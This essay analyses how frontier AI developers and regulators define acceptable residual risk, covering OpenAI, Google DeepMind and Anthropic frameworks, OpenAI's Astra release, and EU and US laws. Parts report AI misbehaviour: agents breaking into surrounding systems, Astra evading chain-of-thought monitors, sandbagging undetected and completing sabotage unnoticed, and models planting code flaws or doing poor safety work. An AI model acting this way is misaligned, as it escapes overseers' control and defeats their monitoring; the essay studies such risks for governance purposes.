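Of the three conditions, public acknowledgement is the most useful to outsiders because it would show when the limit changed. But in every ordinary decision, the Safety Advisory Group already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. The group could therefore find existing safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's are worse, without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing anything. Google's comparison with other public models works the same way, and Google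 has made no equivalent promise to announce when it relies on that comparison.

### What OpenAI's second framework adds

In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework that explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework does, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

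The new framework lowers the bar for what counts as harm but not the capability thresholds. In biology and cybersecurity, the second and third of its three tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. A model that could help kill 60 people but not thousands falls within the definition of harm, but whether it reaches a higher tier depends on much the same abilities as before. The framework also widens the list of dangers by bringing back manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and adding tiers for loss of control. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation and most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

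Under its new rule on acceptance, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two phrases depend on each other for their meaning, so the rule defines neither. But OpenAI also commits to two practices that give staff something to check.

OpenAI's and Google's frameworks treat ambiguous test results differently. OpenAI says it will apply safety margins, for example by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under Google's rules, much depends on whether an ambiguous result triggers an alert and what the experts then decide.

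OpenAI will also document why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". A team might write that a release is acceptable as long as nobody finds a method that reliably defeats the safeguards. If somebody found one, any employee with access to the document could cite that sentence. This commitment is closer to a tripwire than most other parts of these frameworks, but its value depends on how specific the conditions are and who can read them.

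### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic words its standard as a requirement on the company's reasoning. For the most advanced models, the company must be able to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, which places the burden of proof on the developer. When the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic says it is in biology, a developer held to this standard has not met it, while one that only has to act on evidence of danger may continue.

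This wording is weak because people disagree about which arguments are strong. There can also be a strong argument even when a lot of risk remains. Suppose a team has excellent evidence that the chance of catastrophe is no higher than 1 in 1,000 a year. Whether that counts as "contained" depends on how much risk is tolerable, which better evidence cannot settle.

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for all developers. Its promises to delay in the case of automated AI research depend on competitors.

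Under Anthropic's earlier limit on absolute risk, an objecting employee only had to show that the company could not keep to the limit. Now the employee must also establish facts about other companies' models that those companies usually keep secret. Anthropic itself expects to lack this information often. Nobody can show that the company has broken a promise if nobody can establish that the condition attached to it holds.

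Anthropic's conditional promise could come to constrain the company more without any change to the wording. If governments required every developer to show that its models were safe, or if companies let outsiders verify their safety arguments, Anthropic would find it harder to say it could not tell what its competitors were doing.

### The three limits compared

| | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
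|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the limit | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Absolute or marginal | Mainly marginal: the increase in likelihood of harm from a deployment | Reads as absolute, but reviewers also weigh the risk from rivals' models | Reports cover both, and promises to delay depend on competitors |
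| Who accepts the risk | "The appropriate governance function", which Google does not name | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | In the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
| Whether benefits count | Yes, through proportionality and in decisions to release weights openly | Not among the factors the advisory group must consider | Indirectly, since Anthropic counts lost safety research and public benefit as costs of pausing |
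| If the risk exceeds the limit | No outside release until safeguards are adequate; development may continue if the weights are secure | No release; at Critical, development also halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Delay if the conditions about competitors hold; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |

The biggest practical difference is in the last row. OpenAI is the only one of the three to promise a halt in development based on a model's abilities alone. Google's rules would let it keep training a model that had reached its cyber level if it protected the weights. Anthropic would need to know where its competitors stood before deciding whether to halt. OpenAI's rival-release clause applies to Critical systems as well as High ones, so another company's conduct could lower the safeguards OpenAI requires, though it would not by itself cancel the halt.

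The row on benefits is not as clear-cut as it looks. OpenAI's advisory group is not instructed to weigh the benefits of a release, but the framework does not stop the chief executive, who makes the final decision, from weighing them. Google at least tells readers that it weighs benefits against risks.

### How OpenAI applied its limit to Astra

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some of its frontier model training for two weeks, including part of the training of a new model called Astra, which was not involved in the incident. It also tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.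 On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in Google's JavaScript engine, V8. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests against a well-defended browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

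This is strong evidence about inherent risk, and OpenAI drew the unwelcome conclusion from it. The evidence that safeguards had then sufficiently minimized the risk is of a different quality. OpenAI said the safeguards had to cover both malicious users and a model acting without authorization, and reported results for each:

- On its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.
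- In a simulation based on the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards. Astra never did.
- When an automatic reviewer rejected one of its actions, Astra never tried to get round the decision.
- In retrospective tests, the safeguards OpenAI had been using in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

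A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of these requests got through, about a fifth of the share that got through with Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. That overstates the danger to the public, because the requests were deliberately hard and OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals, including classifiers and account monitoring. But neither this post nor the summary published at release explains what refusal rate would have been too low. Readers can therefore tell that Astra was better protected than Sol, but not how close it came to failing the standard or whether it could have failed.

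On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI qualified its results on unauthorized actions in a revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how the Hugging Face simulation related to training. It also warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers had to take into account the model's awareness that it was being tested. The correction is to OpenAI's credit, but it means that, at least in public, the caveats on a central piece of evidence were fuller after the release than at the time of the decision.

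### The risk OpenAI said remained

OpenAI's launch summary did not reduce residual risk to a single rating such as "very low". Its most informative statement about that risk concerns monitoring. Astra, like other reasoning models, writes out a chain of thought before it acts, and OpenAI's monitors check this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

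This admission is more useful than a general one that no safeguard is perfect, because it identifies a specific weakness in a safeguard that OpenAI relies on. OpenAI argued that the weakness was tolerable because it appeared largely when testers instructed the model to hide, and because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. It also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Much of this argument depends on the model's good behaviour in other tests, but test results deserve less trust when a model can underperform on purpose without being caught. I think the argument supports a cautious release better than it supports confidence.

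The finding also shows that one word in a framework can determine which tier a model reaches. In OpenAI's second framework, a model reaches the middle tier for loss of control when it has roughly expert ability on long tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors of its chain of thought. A model that "sometimes" evades monitors during sabotage does not meet that standard. A model that underperforms without being detected comes closer, and OpenAI would have to decide how many kinds of evasion a model must manage to count as reliable.

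### What the Critical label changed

One documented consequence is that OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Another is that it extended its internal monitoring system, which can stop work that looks unauthorized, to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. According to Constantin, the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI warned customers that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company has little commercial reason to accept this expense and disruption unless it expects the measures to prevent something worse.

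OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted its first internal use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it more widely. Staff paused non-compliant work until it complied. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is why internal use needed safeguards, and a forcing function should connect a text to decisions in this way.

The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to tell how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI had already introduced strict controls in response to the incident when it found that Astra might be Critical, and it then strengthened them. The original two-week pause followed the incident, so it is poor evidence that the framework's limit affected OpenAI's decisions. The extra measures after 7 August are better evidence, but OpenAI might have taken them anyway because it had just compromised someone else's systems.

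It is also unclear whether OpenAI carried out the halt it had promised. It held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher security requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Meanwhile, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Under the framework, this could count as a halt in the most important work or as a slowdown that fell short of a halt. The framework requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it does not define how much development has to stop, or whether the duty begins when the company cannot rule out Critical or when it confirms it. Given the safety margin in OpenAI's second framework, the earlier starting point seems more natural.

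When OpenAI wrote version 2 of its framework in 2025, it expected another update before any model became Critical. The definition it applied to Astra on 1 September was still essentially the 2025 one, and version 2 gives examples of adequate safeguards only for High models. OpenAI therefore had to decide what a Critical model needed while it was preparing to release one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described OpenAI's work on securing research systems, monitoring and alignment. By the end of September the company wanted to go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration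 for now and says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practice. If OpenAI adopts such a rule, staff will have a check to make before training as well as before release.

### An outside test that changed a safeguard

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November and is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A smaller companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, stayed below High for self-improvement. Under the framework's 2025 text, the specific requirement for a model rated High in self-improvement is stronger security, which OpenAI already had to provide for Astra because of its other ratings. The self-improvement rating therefore added little to the framework's specific requirements for Astra.

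A clearer case of an assessment changing a model comes from biology. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, describes independent tests of versions of the model with different layers of protection removed. The tests began on 26 October. An early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help evading screening, and it refused less often than earlier models tested in the same way. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The corrected model refused every request on this task.

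Versions with the full set of production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so a reviewer who judged only the complete system would have seen no problem on this test and could have approved it. OpenAI still repaired the inner layer, which is meant to serve as a backup if the classifiers fail or an attacker gets past them.

SecureBio's dates make this better evidence than most of what companies publish about themselves, because an outsider recorded the defect, the warning and the correction before launch. The dates do not show that the words "sufficiently minimize" prompted the repair, since an engineer who learned that a model had lost its refusals might well fix it without consulting a framework. But OpenAI's commitment to stress-test safeguards, with outside help when it judges this warranted, gives the company a reason to arrange such tests, and without this test the fault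 might have reached the released model.

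## Numerical limits and legal duties to justify the accepted risk

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticized AI developers for not saying how much residual risk they consider acceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, published the essay as their view, not its own. The three authors found no acceptable level of risk, and no plan for estimating one, in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. They wanted each company to estimate the chance that it would fail to foresee a dangerous ability, fail to detect one, or fail to find an adequate safeguard, and then to estimate the remaining risk.

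Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic's framework at the time left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand this ability well enough. They argue that the omission could be justified by good evidence that the risk was below some stated percentage, but not by a lack of understanding.

The complaint still largely holds, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all state their general limits in words. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm but not on its probability, which a numerical limit also needs. The capability thresholds that developers use instead take little account of the world outside the company, as Ziosi and colleagues note, so a threshold stays the same even if the number of capable attackers doubles.

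### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked the complaint more systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a company that "may consider" an action earned less than one that promised it. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

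Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. A company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could greatly improve their frameworks by borrowing from one another.

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, partly because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI scored 16%. xAI, which set a misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, scored 13%. No company combined severity with a probability or documented how it had chosen its tolerance. The researchers also found no measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). OpenAI's later report on Astra also lacked such a pass mark.

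The finding on tolerance deserves more trust than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability. SaferAI staff wrote most of the proposal that supplied the ranking's criteria, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it rewrote in 2026. The criteria also record whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so a company could set a capability threshold far too high and still earn the marks.

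A score for a document is also weak evidence of a company's conduct. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. Conversely, a company with strict but unpublished rules would score badly. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, covers more than frameworks and gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google.

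### From a tolerance to a test result

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the proposal behind the criteria, would replace verbal limits with numbers. A developer would start from a "risk tolerance", a limit stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer could instead describe a scenario and give it a numerical probability, such as a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and developers should set and publish their own until regulators do.

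No one can measure a yearly probability directly from a model, so the developer then translates the tolerance into a sign of danger and a sign of protection that staff can measure. The sign of danger is usually a score on a test of the model's abilities. The sign of protection is a measure such as a level of security or a rate of successful jailbreaks. The developer then sets a rule that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain level. If they fall short, development stops until they reach it. Any two of the tolerance, the ability score and the level of protection determine the third.

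*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* includes a fictional example of such a rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of large economic damage below 1% a year. The example puts the damage at $500 million. (The printed sentence refers to damages "below" that sum, which is evidently a slip for "above".)

The paper does not work through the arithmetic, so this example of the rule uses invented figures. Suppose experts estimate that criminals who stole the model would have a 20% chance of causing $500 million of damage within a year, and that level 3 security holds the chance of theft to 5% a year. The risk is then 20% of 5%, or 1%, which is exactly at the limit. The next model scores 80% on Cybench, and the experts raise their estimate from 20% to 40%. With the same security, the risk is now 2%, so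 the developer has to halve the chance of theft to 2.5% or stop.

Security of this kind protects only against theft. Misuse by customers through the developer's own product would need a separate rule and a share of the same 1%. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a "budget" that a company divides among dangers. A company that wanted to sell a strong coding model might assign more of the budget to the risk of cyber attacks, leaving less for other dangers.

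An employee could apply this rule without arguing about what "acceptable" means. If the model has scored 60% and the security team has not reached level 3, work stops. But experts still have to settle that question earlier, when they choose the 20% and the 5%. Campos and colleagues suggest using structured surveys to do this. Experts might say, for instance, which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps the risk within the tolerance.

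The test scores also go out of date. Once every new model gets full marks on a test, as Astra did on one, the test can no longer be used to compare them. The developer would have to find a harder test and survey the experts again, but the 1% could stay the same.

### Objections to numbers

Nobody has statistics on catastrophes caused by AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that loss of control has no relevant history, so any probability has to come from expert judgement or a model of how events might unfold.

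A figure can also look more exact than it is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organization considers its AI system acceptable because the system's risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. The example gives no margin of error. If the true score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, the comparison would not show that the system is within the limit. The paper warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to the choice of metric and to the assumption that conditions stay the same.

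Attackers make that last assumption especially doubtful. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts in March may stop very few in April if somebody publishes a working jailbreak in between.

Errors in the inputs multiply as well. If each of the two estimates in the theft example could be three times too high or too low, the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 9%. Staff under pressure to launch could choose defensible inputs that give an estimate of 0.5%, so a numerical limit can still encourage the distortion that critics fear from any commitment with serious consequences.

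Campos and colleagues argue that a developer without a stated risk tolerance still has one. It accepts some level of risk whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell what that level is. Collman and colleagues consider the objection that critics would dispute any number a company published, and reply that this is "to some extent, the whole point". They would accept a guess, as long as the company shows how uncertain the guess is and updates it.

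The objections are much stronger against estimates than against limits. A company can decide how large a chance of mass death it may impose on the public without accident statistics, because that is mostly a question of values. Two executives who both approve an "acceptable" risk may have 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 in mind, and they won't find out until one of them names a figure. Missing data undermines a confident claim to be below the limit, but a company could allow for this by publishing its estimate as a range and treating the limit as broken if the top of the range exceeds it. The theft example would then fail, since 9% is far above 1%.

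### Safety margins and totals

A safety margin serves the same purpose with a single estimate. In the first worked example, four times as many attempts got through as the developer thought. To stay within its limit of 1 in 10,000 despite that error, the developer would have needed an estimate of 1 in 40,000 or less before launch, and therefore safeguards that appeared to stop at least 97.5% of attempts. The right margin depends on how wrong such estimates tend to be, which a company can learn only by checking its old ones.

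A company can also keep each risk below its limit while its total risk is high. With three independent dangers at 0.5% a year each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.5% a year. The dangers may not be independent. One jailbreak could defeat the filters for both biological and cyber attacks, so those failures would tend to happen together.

Ziosi and colleagues describe several ways other fields add up risks, but found little research on whether they work for advanced AI. The simplest is a weighted sum. Another method, the "globally at least equivalent" principle, lets an organization accept one risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much. This might let an AI company offset a higher chance of a pandemic with a large enough fall in online fraud, which few people outside the company would accept. Deaths, financial losses and violations of privacy have no common unit,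 and nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

Risk can accumulate over time too. Some developers measure marginal risk against rivals' models, and others against their own previous model or an earlier state of the world. If a company lets each new model be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases will multiply the risk by about 2.6, although no single step looks large. A fixed limit on absolute risk would catch the increase.

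### The European Code of Practice

European rules come closest to requiring a stated limit. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from these models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) presents the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance.

Measure 4.1 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, normally requires signatories to set risk tiers that are "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable", including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify that method. They must also leave a safety margin for later gains in ability, weak testing, and safeguards that attackers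 get around. Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

The word "measurable" applies to the tiers, which a company can define by a benchmark score without stating a probability of catastrophe. Another measure does require an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the company can express it in a word such as "moderate". The Code therefore addresses part of the complaint by Collman and colleagues, since signatories must give the regulator an estimate and a justification, though not a number. It also requires them to judge overall risk, for which nobody has a settled method.

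Companies send most of this reasoning to the regulator, the European AI Office, and not to the public. Before a model goes on sale, the company must report in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. The promise in OpenAI's second framework to document such conditions closely matches this passage of the Code, so the Code has evidently influenced the wording of at least one framework. METR (2025) has drafted a template that turns the Code and California's law into framework language, which may make other companies' frameworks more alike.

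Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused (Euronews, 2025) but must still comply with the Act by other means. The chapter's drafters assumed its obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

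The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Its first cases may concern tests that went wrong. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins that summer, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions. The Act exempts research, so an investigation could show whether a company must justify the risk of a model it is still testing.

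### American laws on disclosure and audit

State laws in the United States leave the level of acceptable risk to the companies. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such harm.

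The main duty is disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. They must also send a state agency their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill made summaries of those internal assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

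A developer can also face a fine for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The possibility of a fine gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, because the state's lawyers can try to disprove a promise to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 but have very little to disprove in a promise to keep it at an "acceptable level".

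New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to justify any material change to it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A company that loosened its residual-risk limit would therefore have to explain why. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office can also make rules under the Act, so New York could set more specific requirements without passing another law.

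Illinois has gone further on verification. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check that a company followed its own procedure, but if the procedure ends in a judgement that the risk is "acceptable", they will find it harder to say that the judgement was wrong.

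The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are still to come, and they might govern how much risk a company accepts or only who has to approve it.

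| Rule | Limit on residual risk | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Each company sets its own, normally with measurable capability tiers | Estimate the risk, justify accepting it, and proceed only if it is acceptable | Enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | None | Publish a framework and assessment results | In force since January 2026 |
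| New York's RAISE Act | None | Publish a framework, comply with it and justify changes | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | None | Undergo annual independent audits | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | None so far | Form safety teams, hire auditors and meet control standards | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026, standards by 31 January 2027 |

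### Candour and the risk of penalties

California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and both California and New York prohibit such statements about whether a company is following its framework. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing powers over unfair or deceptive practices. In 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC can use such an inquiry to check whether a company's public claims match its records, even though no federal rule sets an acceptable level of risk.

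Liability affects the three kinds of statement differently. A general admission that no safeguard is perfect carries almost no legal risk. A rating such as "very low" carries more, because lawyers can compare it with what staff wrote to one another at the time. This risk should make companies more careful about reassuring the public, but it could also make them publish fewer or vaguer ratings.

A comment posted with *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. They must discuss it in the reports the law requires, but interviews and essays are voluntary. A cautious lawyer might well have advised Amodei and Hubinger against giving their personal estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Still, people are more likely to sue over false reassurance than over a warning that proved too gloomy, so the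 ban may discourage frank warnings less than the comment suggests.

Both states exempt a company's statements about compliance if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and California's exemption also covers statements about risk. This protects an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, and it favours a company that can produce the reasoning behind its figure. But an engineer's email that put the risk ten times higher than the published rating could be evidence of bad faith. Managers might therefore discourage staff from writing such emails, which would leave the company worse informed about its own risk.

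The state fines are probably too small to have much influence by themselves. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer covered by the New York law, while the maximum European fine of 3% would be at least $15 million for the same developer. For a large developer, an investigation, with its subpoenas and testimony, may be a stronger deterrent than a state fine. Regulators could protect candid companies by requiring every developer to report its estimate in the same form. A company with a high estimate would then not stand out merely for reporting one at all.

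## What published risk reports claim and what outside reviewers found

Anthropic has published the fullest series of residual-risk ratings so far. The series began in October 2025 with the pilot report, which covered only harm from misaligned models. Bowman and colleagues wrote it as practice for duties the company might take on later. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four threats. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from one new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In August, a second *Risk Report* (2026), 186 pages long, rated the four threats again.

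| Threat | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organization that uses it | Very low, but not completely negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Low |
| Automated research: AI speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power or escape control | Not rated | Very low | Not rated | Low |
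| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, made by individuals or small groups | Not rated | Very low but not negligible (corrected in August to low) | Not rated | Low |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapon, made by better-resourced teams | Not rated | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Not rated | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

On these labels, three of the four ratings rose one step in six months and none fell. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, counts only two rises because it describes automated research as staying at "low", although the February table rates that threat "very low". Anthropic invited this confusion by saying in its February summary that risks were low for every threat, when it had rated three of them "very low". Someone who remembered only the summary would have noticed no change in August.

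### How Anthropic builds a rating

For each threat in its risk reports, Anthropic describes how the harm could come about, what its models can do and tend to do, and which safeguards are in place. It then makes an overall judgement of both marginal and absolute risk. The reports cover the whole company, including models that only its staff can use.

The February chapter on misalignment is about 45 pages long and ends with a short label. Anthropic listed eight pathways to harm, including a model quietly doing poor work on safety research and a model planting flaws in computer code for a later model to exploit. The company argued that its main model, Claude Opus 4.6, was unlikely to do such things because earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous aims and tests of Opus 4.6 had found none. Anthropic also thought the model wasn't capable enough to have fooled those tests, or to plan much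 without writing its reasoning down. Monitoring and security were meant to catch any attempt that happened anyway.

In April Anthropic put the same reasoning more simply. A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so the company assessed the chance of each separately and combined them. If there is a 1% chance that a model would make an attempt and a 10% chance that the attempt would get past the safeguards, the risk is 0.1%.

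Both estimates depend on the model being bad at concealment, since a model that could hide its aims from testers could probably hide its actions from monitors too. Suppose Anthropic is 95% sure that a model lacks this ability, and that the 0.1% is right if so. Suppose also that in the other 5% of cases, where the tests are weak evidence, the chance of an attempt is 20% and the chance of success is 90%, for a risk of 18%. The overall risk is then about 1%, ten times the original figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from those 5% of cases. These numbers are invented, but any rating built this way will be very sensitive to how sure the company is that the model is bad at concealment.

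The first claim in Anthropic's August argument is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic listed the possibility that this assumption was wrong among the report's limitations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the claim for now but points out that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the company's other claims fail if this one does.

He rejects a different claim, that the eight pathways are a sufficient list of what could go wrong. Anthropic chose its defences with those eight in mind, so finding that they hold against all eight is little evidence that they would hold against a ninth that nobody listed. The evidence would be stronger if someone else had drawn up the list after the defences were in place. Anthropic presents the pathways as the best it could think of, which is reasonable for directing work but a weak basis for a rating meant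 to cover the total risk.

### What "very low but not negligible" conveys

Anthropic does not attach a probability or time period to its labels. "Very low but not negligible" conveys that the company thinks a catastrophe by this route is improbable but lacks the evidence to dismiss it. Automated research was the only threat it rated "very low" without adding "but not negligible", which suggests it was most confident about that threat.

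The reports also use "catastrophic" more narrowly than California's SB 53 does. Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental breakdown of global systems, whereas 50 deaths or serious injuries can be enough under the law. A "very low" rating could therefore be correct even if an attack that killed hundreds were much more likely.

In assessing misalignment, Anthropic focused on events that would raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 4% to 6%. Its "very low" rating is a judgement about the chance of such an event, not about the likelihood of catastrophe itself, so it is compatible with believing that AI is very dangerous overall.

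The February report also describes two situations that serve as reference points for the scale. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything closely, Anthropic would consider serious harm of this kind "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight, it would consider the harm "highly plausible". In April, Anthropic described the same two situations but used vaguer wording for the second, saying only that the likelihood would be "higher".

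Meanwhile, the models were moving towards that second situation. In February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours. In April, it wrote "hours or days" when describing Mythos Preview. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February text would lead readers to expect a rising rating.

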